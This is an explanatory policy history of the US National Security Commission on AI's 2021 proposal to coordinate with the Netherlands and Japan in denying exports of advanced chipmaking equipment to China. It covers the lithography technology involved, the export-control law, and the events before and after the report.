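# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 proposal to control chipmaking equipment exports, and what followed

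## What do the machines do, and how can a government control their export?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was an independent body that advised the US Congress and the President. Congress created it in August 2018, in the annual act authorising defence spending, and asked it how the country should advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs" (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2020). Because members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, President Trump (2018) said in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* that his administration would treat the commission as separate from the executive branch. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission published its final report on 1 March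 2021 and closed on 1 October that year.

Most of the report dealt with matters such as research budgets, military adoption of AI and the supply of skilled people. It also recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan by default refuse to license exports to China of the machines that make advanced chips. Few companies can build those machines, and nearly all of the leading ones are headquartered in those three countries.

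### How a fab builds a chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. The factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time, and a modern chip has dozens of layers. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer for the Dutch toolmaker ASML, describes how each layer is made. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a plate that holds the pattern, or bounces it off the plate, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the resist. The exposed resist becomes easier or harder to dissolve, depending on its type, so a chemical bath can wash part of the resist away and leave a stencil. An etching machine cuts the pattern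 into the film through the gaps. At some layers the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. Inspection and measurement machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with those beneath it. The whole process takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months.

| Type of machine | Leading makers |
|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
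| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) |

Lithography is the most lopsided market. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from spring 2026, puts ASML's share at about 83%, and at 100% for machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2025 ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion machines, the best of the older kind, which use deep ultraviolet light. Nikon is the only other maker of immersion machines. American firms make most of the sales in deposition, etching and inspection, but they have capable rivals abroad. So when the United States first restricted sales on its own, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA complained that Tokyo Electron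 and ASM International would take the business.

China also has toolmakers, but almost every branch of its equipment industry had serious weaknesses, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University whose director, Jason Matheny, sat on the commission. The weakest branches were lithography, measurement and inspection. CSET still thought it possible for China to catch up, given its money and determination.

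Chips come in generations, or nodes, with names such as 16nm, 7nm and 5nm. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that until the mid-1990s, the number matched two dimensions of the chip. One was the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. The other was the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. The two dimensions later diverged. Intel's 22nm chips of 2011 had 26nm gates, a 40nm half-pitch and no important feature that measured 22nm.

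Today a node name is a trade name for a generation, and a smaller number means a newer one. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists minimum wire pitches for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC of 64nm at the 16nm node, 40nm at 7nm and 28nm at 5nm. But an industry roadmap that Moore cites puts the pitch of 5nm chips at 36nm. So a regulator who writes only "5nm" into a rule has not specified what the rule covers.

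### What limits the size of a printed line

A single formula, the Rayleigh criterion, sets the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

$$\text{smallest half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the resist's quality and the way the light strikes the pattern. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

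Immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm. A layer of water between the last lens and the wafer allows a numerical aperture above 1, and the best of these machines reach 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With k1 at 0.27, close to its lower limit, the smallest half-pitch is 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or about 39nm.

EUV machines cut the wavelength to 13.5nm, which takes a great deal of engineering. The machine makes this light, which ordinary lasers can't produce, by firing laser pulses at falling droplets, first to flatten each one and then to vaporise it into a glowing plasma. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, this happens 50,000 times a second. Nearly all materials absorb EUV light, so the machine uses very smooth mirrors instead of lenses and keeps them in a vacuum. The numerical aperture is only 0.33 in the standard model (0.55 in the newest), but the short wavelength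 more than compensates. With a relaxed k1 of 0.32, the standard model's half-pitch is 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13nm.

Doubling these figures gives the full pitch. One immersion exposure can print wires about 77nm apart, and one EUV exposure can print them about 26nm apart. By this estimate, in a single exposure an EUV machine can just print the 28nm pitch of TSMC's 5nm node, while an immersion machine cannot print even the 64nm pitch of the 16nm node.

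### How older machines make newer chips

Chipmakers get around the limit with multipatterning, which means making one layer in several passes. The simplest version splits a dense pattern between two plates. The fab exposes and etches the first half, then exposes and etches the second half in the gaps. A subtler version needs only one exposure. The fab prints a row of widely spaced lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film back until it remains only on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one, which halves the pitch. Repeating the process halves it again.

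Halving the 77nm pitch of an immersion machine once gives about 39nm, barely enough for the 40nm wires of TSMC's 7nm node. Halving it twice gives 19nm. TSMC made its first 7nm chips in 2018 with immersion machines alone, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, later made the same class of chip without EUV.

SemiAnalysis worked backwards from the final pitch to see how much further the method could go. To end with a 28nm pitch after two halvings, a fab must first print lines 112nm apart, a half-pitch of 56nm. On an immersion machine that requires a k1 of only 0.39, which is comfortable. SemiAnalysis then did the same calculation for "dry" 193nm machines, an older type with no water layer and a numerical aperture of 0.93. Those could in principle produce the 40nm pitch of a 7nm chip at a k1 of 0.385. These calculations cover only optics. A machine must also place each pattern precisely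 on top of the last, which is called overlay, and SemiAnalysis left open where overlay would rule out the older models. Even so, the results make it hard to decide which machines to ban, because they show no obvious cutoff.

Multipatterning adds work. According to ASML figures reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Litho options after 10nm*, a chip made with immersion machines needs six lithography steps at 28nm, eight at 20nm, 23 at 10nm and 34 at 7nm. Using EUV alone cuts the 7nm figure to nine, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. ASML had EUV machines to sell when it released these numbers, so they may favor EUV, though nobody in the industry seems to dispute that it reduces the number of steps. Each added pass also requires more deposition, etching and measurement, keeps the wafer in the fab longer, and adds another chance of misalignment. If every lithography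 step spoiled one chip in a hundred (an invented rate, to show how small losses compound), nine steps would leave about 91% of the chips working and 34 steps about 71%.

Whether that price is prohibitive depends on who is paying. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV* said that immersion multipatterning would become "too unwieldy and expensive" at 5nm, which was surely right for a company competing with TSMC. SemiAnalysis, which was considering what a state could afford, estimated that doubling the cost of lithography at a 14nm-class node would raise the cost of a finished wafer by only about 19%, an increase Chinese subsidies could absorb.

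Multipatterning shifts much of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, so a country without EUV machines needs more of the deposition and etching equipment that American and Japanese firms sell. The same immersion machine can print car and industrial chips at old nodes in single exposures and 7nm processors in multiple passes, so an export official cannot tell from the machine alone what it will make. Even at TSMC's 3nm node, immersion machines handle most of the patterning.

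### What the law can reach

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends largely on BIS's policy for that kind of application. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) treats a presumption of denial as effectively a ban. Case-by-case review leaves much more room for politics. In August 2025, for example, BIS used that discretion to approve sales of one of Nvidia's AI chips to China on terms that gave the US government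 15% of the proceeds (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

BIS can attach a licence requirement to an item, a use or a customer. A list-based control covers any item that fits a technical description on the Commerce Control List, whoever the buyer is, although it may apply only to certain destinations. An end-use control covers unlisted items intended for a particular purpose, which until 2022 had to involve weapons of mass destruction. An end-user control covers named customers, chiefly those on the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. BIS can also restrict services, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a foreign fab even if no American goods are supplied. Such restrictions are effective in chipmaking because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

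Suppose a Chinese fab wants to buy an immersion machine. A list-based control stops the sale if the model meets the description, even if the fab plans to make chips for washing machines. The obvious way to avoid the control is to sell a model that falls just short of the description. An end-use control would allow the sale for washing-machine chips, but it depends on the exporter knowing what the fab will do, this year and later, and a fab can reassign its machines after delivery. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Western governments did not know which nodes China's existing machines were producing. An end-user control is easy to apply, but it is also easy to escape because it covers only the organisations on the list. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sold its Honor phone business to a state-backed consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed dealing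 with American suppliers.

These controls work for goods that leave the United States, but ASML ships from the Netherlands. US law has two ways of following goods abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends licence requirements to things made in other countries if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or are made with equipment that is. In 2020 BIS used it to cover any firm in the world that made chips for Huawei with American tools. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign machine is subject to US law if its controlled American content exceeds a set share. BIS can set that share very low. In December 2024 it claimed authority over certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chips, and it counted any chip made with American equipment as American. Allen and Goldston observe that this includes practically every chip in the world.

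ASML long said that its machines contained little US technology, so it could keep shipping everything except EUV machines to China. SemiAnalysis doubted this because a San Diego company that ASML had bought develops the light sources. By early 2023 the US government probably had the legal power to restrict these sales itself, but it chose to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

The established forum for such negotiations is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. It dates from 1996 and succeeded the Cold War committee through which Western countries had limited exports to the Soviet bloc. It is not a treaty, and its lists have legal force in a member country only once that country's government writes them into national law. Every member, including Russia, must consent before an item is added. Members can usually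 add items only once a year, and the process can take up to three years even when nobody objects. China is not a member, but the founding document rules out controls aimed at any single state, so Wassenaar could not have adopted a measure specifically against China.

Members may also control goods on their own authority, and both the Netherlands and Japan have laws that let them do so. Those laws reach less far than American ones, because no US ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. For example, when Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 for sales of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese suppliers legally moved production to their subsidiaries there and kept selling.

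## What had already been done or argued before the report?

By March 2021 the US government had been trying for nearly three years to keep the most advanced chipmaking technology out of China. Its legal tools mostly dated from an earlier era, and Congress had tried to give it a new tool.

### The lists that Congress asked for

The defence act of August 2018 that created the commission also contained the Export Control Reform Act, which required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and not yet controlled. Neither Congress nor Commerce formally defined the two words. According to the commission's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), people generally took "emerging" to mean technologies that might become a threat in the coming years, and "foundational" to mean underlying technologies on which progress in many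 fields depends.

Commerce started quickly. In November 2018 BIS asked for public comment on 14 categories of technology that might count as emerging, including AI, which it divided into 12 types, from computer vision to AI chips. The Washington lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady (2020) recounts in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* that many of the 250 or more replies objected that the categories were too broad, or that nobody yet understood the technologies well enough to control them. The process then stalled, and Commerce officials blamed a shortage of staff. Their advisory committee on emerging technology, about 20 experts from companies, universities and think tanks, did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. BIS did restrict one kind of AI software in January 2020, for analysing geographic imagery, but through a separate fast-track procedure.

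The delay also weakened the screening of foreign investment. A companion law let the government require foreign investors to disclose minority stakes in American firms that made "critical technologies", but that term mostly meant items already under export control. Until Commerce named new technologies, Chinese investors could buy small stakes in most American AI companies without telling the government.

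In July 2020 the commission proposed an executive order that would give Commerce 120 days to produce both lists. In the *Blueprint for Action*, the part of its final report that turns recommendations into detailed steps, it wrote that as of March 2021 Commerce had not identified any technologies under the Act. It called the delay "unacceptable" and asked for first lists by the end of the year. The count may be a little harsh, since the commission supports its criticism by citing an October 2020 law firm alert whose title begins "New Controls on Emerging Technologies Released". Commerce had apparently issued something under that name, but the commission evidently did not think it satisfied the Act.

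Some chipmaking equipment was already on the Commerce Control List, so exporters needed a licence to send it to any buyer in China. But the United States approved most applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. Before the commission reported, American officials twice took further steps to keep advanced equipment from one Chinese customer, SMIC.

### The EUV machine that never shipped

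SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to a Nikkei Asian Review report cited in Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. ASML has never named the customer. ASML needed a Dutch licence for the sale because EUV machines are on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list and China is not a member of the arrangement. Older lithography machines did not need one, as Optics.org explained in *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020). The Dutch government granted the licence.

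American officials spent the next year or so trying to undo that decision. The fullest account is Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, from January 2020, which relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the effort. The officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The de minimis rule let them require an American licence if controlled American components made up more than 25% of the machine's value, so the Commerce Department audited the machine. One source told Reuters that the share was too low.

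The United States therefore had to rely on persuading the Dutch government. The two governments held at least four rounds of talks, some of them at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019, and Defense Department officials explained the security risks to their Dutch counterparts. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where the deputy national security adviser raised the sale with Dutch officials. Rutte also received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

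ASML's licence had expired, unused, on 30 June, and shortly after the White House visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it. (The commission later wrote that the contract had expired, but Reuters, citing the Dutch foreign ministry's public database, and ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, both say it was the licence.) ASML applied for a new licence, and in January 2020 Wennink said he was surprised at how long the answer was taking.

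Reuters judged that American pressure on the Dutch government "appears to have worked", and this seems right, although the government would not discuss the case. It had licensed the sale a year earlier and changed its mind after a year of lobbying. The Dutch also had no obvious reason of their own to do so. Clingendael (2019), a Dutch institute for international relations, wrote that August that the Netherlands and the European Union did not wish to use export controls to curb China's technological rise. The American ambassador in The Hague later confirmed that his government did not want the machine to go to China, while his Chinese counterpart suggested that a refusal might have consequences. ASML denied that American pressure was responsible in the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*, but its spokeswoman said only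 that the company was waiting for the Dutch authorities to process its request. The authorities could still have been taking their time because Washington had asked them to.

The Dutch government did not announce a general policy either. In March 2021 the commission noted that the Dutch still had not said whether they would approve future sales. They seem to have approved none. ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, after Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was worried that one might have reached the country (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

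Wennink said the delay would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances, because customers in other countries would buy the machines. ASML also kept shipping its older models to China and expected its sales there to grow in 2020. American diplomacy had blocked sales of EUV machines to China but not sales of immersion lithography machines.

### SMIC on the Entity List

On 18 December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List. Its rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), cites China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which civilian industry is supposed to serve the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in the Chinese military industry. From that day, exporters needed a licence to send the eleven companies anything US export law covers, including the most ordinary parts.

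BIS would presume denial of applications for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and would review all others case by case.

The word "uniquely" meant that the stricter policy covered very little equipment. Most chipmaking machines work at many nodes, so the supplier of an immersion or etching machine could argue that advanced chips did not uniquely require it. Such an application would go to case-by-case review, and SMIC's suppliers later obtained many licences that way. EUV machines are the clearest example of equipment that only the newest nodes need, and the Dutch were already withholding those.

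Commerce officials presented the listing as a precaution. One told reporters that SMIC was mostly making older-generation chips and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to produce chips at 10nm and below, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official called the threshold a "forward-looking technology redline". SMIC itself expected the listing to hold back its work at 10nm and below, as Yicai Global reported in *SMIC's Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses*.

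The redline applied only to SMIC's group. Chinese chipmakers that were not on the Entity List could still order the same equipment under the older, looser rules. It also covered only goods subject to US law, and ASML said that most of what it sold was not. The officials knew this was a weakness, and one said they were working with "like-minded governments" on a uniform approach to SMIC. The officials had a month left in office and said they were briefing President-elect Biden's team on the controls but not coordinating with it.

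### Three drafts of the commission's idea

The commission had been working on the same problem since 2019. In its interim report, published that November, it urged the government to keep using export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, particularly chipmaking equipment. It said that about 90% of the equipment industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. It insisted that any controls be multilateral, because it thought that if the United States acted alone, American firms would lose business and Chinese buyers would get the equipment anyway.

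This was more a direction than a plan, since the commission did not say which machines it had in mind, which chips it wanted to prevent, or how officials should treat licence applications. Abdelhady read the proposal as a preference for joint controls with the Dutch and the Japanese. The commission wanted more American research spending to make up for the harm to American firms, but Abdelhady noted that it did not address whether allies should get any of the money, although the proposal depended on them.

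The recommendations of July 2020 were far more specific. The commission now laid down three conditions for any new export control on emerging technology:

- It should aim at a chokepoint where it would hurt a rival's military capabilities much more than American industry.
- It should have a clear objective, and take account of how long the rival would need to build a substitute.
- The United States should coordinate it with every key ally that can make the same thing.

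The commission acknowledged that such controls would slow a competitor but not stop it. It then applied the conditions to lithography, saying that the United States must work with the Netherlands and Japan to "prohibit" exports of both EUV and immersion machines to China. Khan and Flynn (2020) had made a similar argument earlier that year in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, and the commission cited their work.

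The commission wanted the ban to restrict Chinese production at 45nm and below, the range it considered most useful for advanced AI. This threshold covered even old technology. Chipmakers had first mass-produced 45nm chips in 2007, according to Khan and Flynn, and SMIC was already making 14nm chips in small numbers. The commission reasoned that China's toolmakers were much less advanced than its fabs. They had little ability to build lithography machines for anything below 90nm, so without imports Chinese fabs would struggle to add capacity or repair the machines they had. The commission conceded that officials would have to keep revisiting the threshold to avoid harming industry unnecessarily.

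It also proposed that the United States formally adopt what had been an informal goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing. To compensate the allies, it proposed that Congress give tax credits or subsidies to American firms that bought chipmaking equipment, including Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, so that new fabs in the United States would replace some of the lost Chinese demand. This partly answered Abdelhady's point.

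By January 2021, when the commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) appeared, the proposal had changed in three ways. The threshold had moved from 45nm to 16nm, a node that dates from 2014. The commission had dropped the word "prohibit" and now asked the three governments to align their licensing towards "presumptive denial". It had also widened the request from lithography alone, in the July version, to high-end chipmaking equipment in general, with EUV and immersion lithography as the main examples.

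The new threshold made the proposal sound narrower than it was. An immersion machine that can make 16nm chips can usually make 45nm chips too, and the draft still named immersion machines without specifying models. The forecast did become more modest. The commission now expected the controls to slow China's efforts to make 7nm or 5nm chips "at scale", and to constrain its output at 16nm and below by making it hard to repair or replace machines. The change from prohibition to presumptive denial was partly a matter of form, but it did leave officials room for exceptions. It also meant that the commission was asking the Dutch and Japanese only to change how they used their licensing systems.

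The final report of March 2021 kept the core of this draft. Little in it was new to anyone who had followed the commission, but it went beyond existing US policy on three points:

- It covered immersion lithography. The American campaign in The Hague had concerned one EUV machine, and ASML was still selling older models to Chinese fabs.
- It made refusal the default for all of China. The Entity List reached only the organisations named on it, and for SMIC's group BIS presumed denial only for a narrow class of items.
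- It asked three governments to adopt the same licensing policy. Until then Washington had lobbied the Dutch over a single licence, and had only begun to seek a common approach to SMIC.

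## What exactly did the commission propose in March 2021?

The proposal on chipmaking equipment takes up less than two pages of the commission's roughly 750-page report. The commission (NSCAI) approved the report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Chapter 14, on technology protection, contains the argument for controlling equipment, and the matching chapter of the *Blueprint for Action* contains the instructions to officials. The *Blueprint* chapter ends with the full text of an executive order for the President to sign.

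### Refusal as the default

The commission proposed that the State and Commerce departments work with the Netherlands and Japan so that all three countries would, by default, deny export licenses for sales of "high-end" chipmaking equipment to China. It emphasized EUV and immersion lithography machines, which it described as "capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below".

That last clause is ambiguous. It could mean that the policy covers all immersion machines, because all of them can make 16nm chips, or that it covers only the ones that can. An endnote supports the narrower reading. In it, the commission wrote that immersion machines can mass-produce chips at 28nm or below, and that "more sophisticated" ones can go under 16nm. But it named no models and gave no measurable property, such as overlay, that a licensing officer could use to identify the more sophisticated machines.

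On either reading, the test was stricter than the "uniquely required" test that BIS had applied to SMIC three months earlier, because it covered any machine that could make 16nm chips, whatever else the machine could make. The word "particularly" also left the category open to other equipment. Many etching and deposition machines also work at 16nm, though the commission named none of them at this stage.

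The policy would also have covered specialised components for EUV machines. The commission listed light sources, mirrors, laser amplifiers and "resist processing tools". The last of these are separate machines, and their leading maker is Japan's Tokyo Electron, so the proposal would have affected other Japanese equipment as well as Nikon's immersion machines.

The commission predicted that the controls would make it difficult for China to build a cutting-edge chip industry, and would also degrade the more advanced part of its older production "by complicating equipment repairs". Chinese fabs had no EUV machines to repair, so the second effect depended on governments also refusing spare parts for immersion machines. Oddly, the commission listed no such parts and did not explicitly ask governments to refuse them.

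Presumptive denial also left a legal gap, because it is a way of deciding licence applications and has no effect on sales that need no licence. According to CSET, American list-based controls then covered some machines for lithography, deposition and several other steps, but none for etching or process control. The Dutch government would have had to require licences for immersion machines before it could refuse any.

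The commission may not have realized that the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list didn't cover immersion lithography machines. A footnote in NSCAI's January draft notes that the list includes lithography equipment able to make features of 45nm or below, which gives the impression that immersion machines were already on it. However, Wassenaar calculates a machine's finest feature with a version of the Rayleigh formula that fixes k1 at 0.35. For the best immersion machines, that gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50nm, just above the limit. The formula ignores multipatterning, so a machine that could help make 7nm chips counted as a 50nm machine.

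### What would come next

The commission also asked the Commerce and State Departments to assess how well existing American equipment controls were working against China's chip industry. The United States "could" then consider controls on other chokepoints, depending on the result and on whether the Netherlands and Japan agreed to the lithography policy.

The commission gave the example of atomic layer etching, which cuts very small features precisely by removing material about one layer of atoms at a time. The United States would control exports of these tools together with Japan and the United Kingdom. American list-based controls did not cover etching machines, so the United States would have had to write a new control, not just handle license applications more strictly.

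The commission cited research by Saif Khan at CSET for the example. CSET's policy brief on that research, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, also names Taiwan, South Korea and Germany among the allies with an advantage somewhere in the supply chain. Looking for further chokepoints could therefore have involved several more governments, each with its own companies to protect.

This part of the plan was much vaguer than the rest. It set no deadline and gave no way to measure whether China had slowed down. Nor did the commission explain what Washington should do if the Dutch or the Japanese refused, such as whether to look for other chokepoints or stop.

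### The draft executive order

The order opens with four principles for controlling dual-use technology:

- Export controls cannot replace investment. They are meant to slow competitors, not "stop them in their tracks".
- The government should plan controls together with support for the American industries that the controls would hurt.
- Controls must be targeted, have a strategic aim and be coordinated with allies.
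- The government should use export controls sparingly but screen foreign investment more widely.

The third principle contains a three-part test, almost unchanged from the July 2020 conditions: a well-chosen chokepoint, a clear objective that allows for the time and cost of developing a substitute, and coordination with allied producers. An executive order containing the test would have guided every later control on emerging dual-use technology.

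The commission's proposal passes most of this test. Lithography was about as good a chokepoint as the industry had, and coordination was central to the plan. The proposal does less well on the second part, because the commission stated an objective but did not estimate how many years China would need to build its own immersion machines.

The rest of the order assigns the work:

| Section | What it would require | Deadline |
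|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | A task force under the commerce secretary lists emerging and foundational technologies | 120 days |
| 6 | Commerce's advisory committees comment on any rule about those technologies before it is issued | None |
| 7 | The secretary of state hosts a meeting on chipmaking equipment, then reports to the President | 180 days for the meeting, 60 more for the report |
| 8 | Commerce sets up a network of outside research centres to advise on rules and licence applications | None |
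| 9 | Commerce and the Treasury report on using AI to help review applications | 180 days |

Section 7 of the order would have started work on the equipment proposal by having the secretary of state invite senior officials to a meeting. They would come from Japan, the Netherlands and, "if deemed appropriate", other allies that make such equipment. A report to the President would cover whether those countries were selling the equipment to China, what regulatory changes each would have to make, how willing it was to make them, and what further cooperation was possible. If President Biden had signed the order on the day the commission published it, the meeting would have been due by late August 2021 and the report by late October.

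Section 7 is unclear about which equipment it covers. It describes the meeting's purpose as moving the allies toward presumptive denial of exports of "semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", without the words "high-end" or the 16nm threshold. Read literally, that wording would cover machines for making simple chips at decades-old nodes.

An earlier sentence in the section does contain a limit, describing the countries to invite as makers of equipment "listed by the Wassenaar Arrangement or identified by the Task Force". The commission probably meant that limit to apply to the controls too, since a ban on all equipment would contradict the order's demand for targeted measures. But the limit would have left a lot for the task force to decide. For example, the task force would have had to identify immersion machines, which Section 7 names but which were not on the Wassenaar list. The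 task force's lists were due 60 days before the meeting.

The commission's wording on the allies also varies. In the main text of the Blueprint, the three states "should establish" presumptive denial. In the order and the commission's web summary, *Technology Protection*, the goal is to align policies "toward" it. The softer wording is more realistic, because a President can't order the Dutch government to refuse a licence.

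To help address that problem, the commission also wanted American diplomats to urge allies to pass laws that would let them impose export controls on their own authority. It wrote that many allies lacked such laws and left the decisions to Wassenaar or the European Union. This advice mattered little for the Netherlands and Japan, which already had the necessary powers, but it would have mattered more for any other countries that the United States later wanted to bring in.

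Other measures addressed the American government's lack of technical knowledge. The commission wanted BIS to hear from outside experts before it issued any control on emerging or foundational technology, partly to avoid counterproductive rules. It also proposed software that would score licence applications by risk before a person looked at them. It thought such software might eventually decide some applications "without human involvement".

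The order leaves out several of the Blueprint's recommendations, including the appeal to allies to pass new laws, the review of existing equipment controls and the measures on AI chips.

### Two generations ahead

The controls served the commission's broader goal, proposed in July 2020, of staying two generations ahead of China in designing and making the most advanced chips. The commission wrote in its January draft that it wanted to state the goal plainly so that the government could organise its efforts around it and measure progress.

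The United States was strong in chip design, but Taiwan and South Korea had the big lead over China in manufacturing, so it isn't obvious whose lead the government should measure. According to the same draft, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea were already making 5nm chips, while Chinese firms were making 12nm chips. Intel, the leading American manufacturer, did not expect to make 7nm chips in its own fabs until at least 2022.

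Robert Work, the vice chair, acknowledged this when the commission presented its report. According to WestExec, he said that the United States had a two-generation lead but was "110 miles away" from being perhaps two generations behind, because China might absorb Taiwan. The commission therefore added a second goal of having several sources of cutting-edge chips inside the United States.

To pay for this, the commission asked Congress for a 40% refundable tax credit on fabs and their equipment. Its January draft supported the request with figures from a report by the consultancy BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group. According to the report, existing American incentives cut the cost of a fab by 10 to 15%, compared with 25 to 30% in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The commission also wanted about $12 billion for chip research over five years. A commission official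 told Reuters that its "No. 1 'protect' strategy" was to run faster than China's chip industry, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

As in the July version, the tax credit was also meant to make up for the allies' lost sales. China accounted for 29% of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018, and the commission was asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up part of that market. In an endnote, the commission wrote that new customers mattered especially to allied governments that might hesitate to hurt important domestic firms.

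The 16nm threshold does not quite match the two-generation goal. TSMC had gone from 16nm to 10nm, then 7nm, then 5nm, so in March 2021 the threshold was already three generations behind the most advanced production, and it would fall further behind with every new node. Maintaining a two-generation gap would require updating the threshold, but the Blueprint contains no procedure for doing so.

### What the commission left alone

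The commission advised against broad controls on general-purpose chips. It thought such "sweeping controls" would badly damage the American chip industry and might leave the country less competitive overall.

The commission proposed controls much lighter than presumptive denial for the most powerful AI chips. Commerce would prohibit their use in mass surveillance, and American firms selling them to China would have to certify that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses. The firms would send BIS a quarterly list of all such sales, with quantities and buyers' names. These rules would apply only to chips above a performance threshold, which Commerce would raise as chips improved.

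Under NSCAI's January draft, sellers would certify their own sales, and the draft explicitly says they would not need a license. It cites reports that American chips were powering a supercomputer in Xinjiang that the authorities used for mass surveillance of Uyghurs. The commission wanted to stop American firms from knowingly taking part in such abuses. It did not expect to keep the chips from the Chinese state, and conceded in the Blueprint that end-use controls "will not be effective at preventing technology transfer to determined adversaries".

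The commission was trying to limit China's ability to make advanced chips, but it was willing to let China go on buying them. Under its plan, a seller could ship ten thousand of the best American AI chips to the data centres of a Chinese internet company that was not on the Entity List, as long as the seller signed a certificate first and reported the sale at the end of the quarter. If a Chinese fab wanted one advanced immersion lithography machine, even to make much weaker chips, officials would review the licence application with a presumption of denial.

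### First reactions

Asia Times' *China's ambitions threatened by US equipment ban* (2021) said the major American media "largely ignored" the commission's report, while Chinese political websites put it in their headlines. Industry officials warned in the same article that if the United States tried to choke off China's chip industry, China might stop exporting rare-earth minerals or obstruct the Chinese operations of companies such as Apple.

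Several early readers thought the report moderate. Klein's South China Morning Post article, *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, emphasised the commission's view that the United States could compete without "severing all technology commerce". Lemert and Runde (2021) noted in Lawfare that the commission recommended "only tailored restrictions". The proposals were moderate compared with a general break in trade.

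The proposal looked less modest from the Netherlands. *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, an article by van Gerven in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, pointed out that existing restrictions affected only EUV machines and that the United States might now push to extend them to immersion machines. These older models were selling well for ASML. Asia Times put the company's sales to China at five times their 2016 level, and in the same month ASML announced that it had extended a purchase agreement with SMIC to the end of 2021.

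Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul responded to the extended agreement on 18 March with a letter to the new commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2021). They cited the commission's recommendation and asked her to negotiate a common licensing policy with the allies and to persuade the Dutch to block the sales to SMIC. They also noted that Wassenaar had stopped controlling deep ultraviolet machines in 2014.

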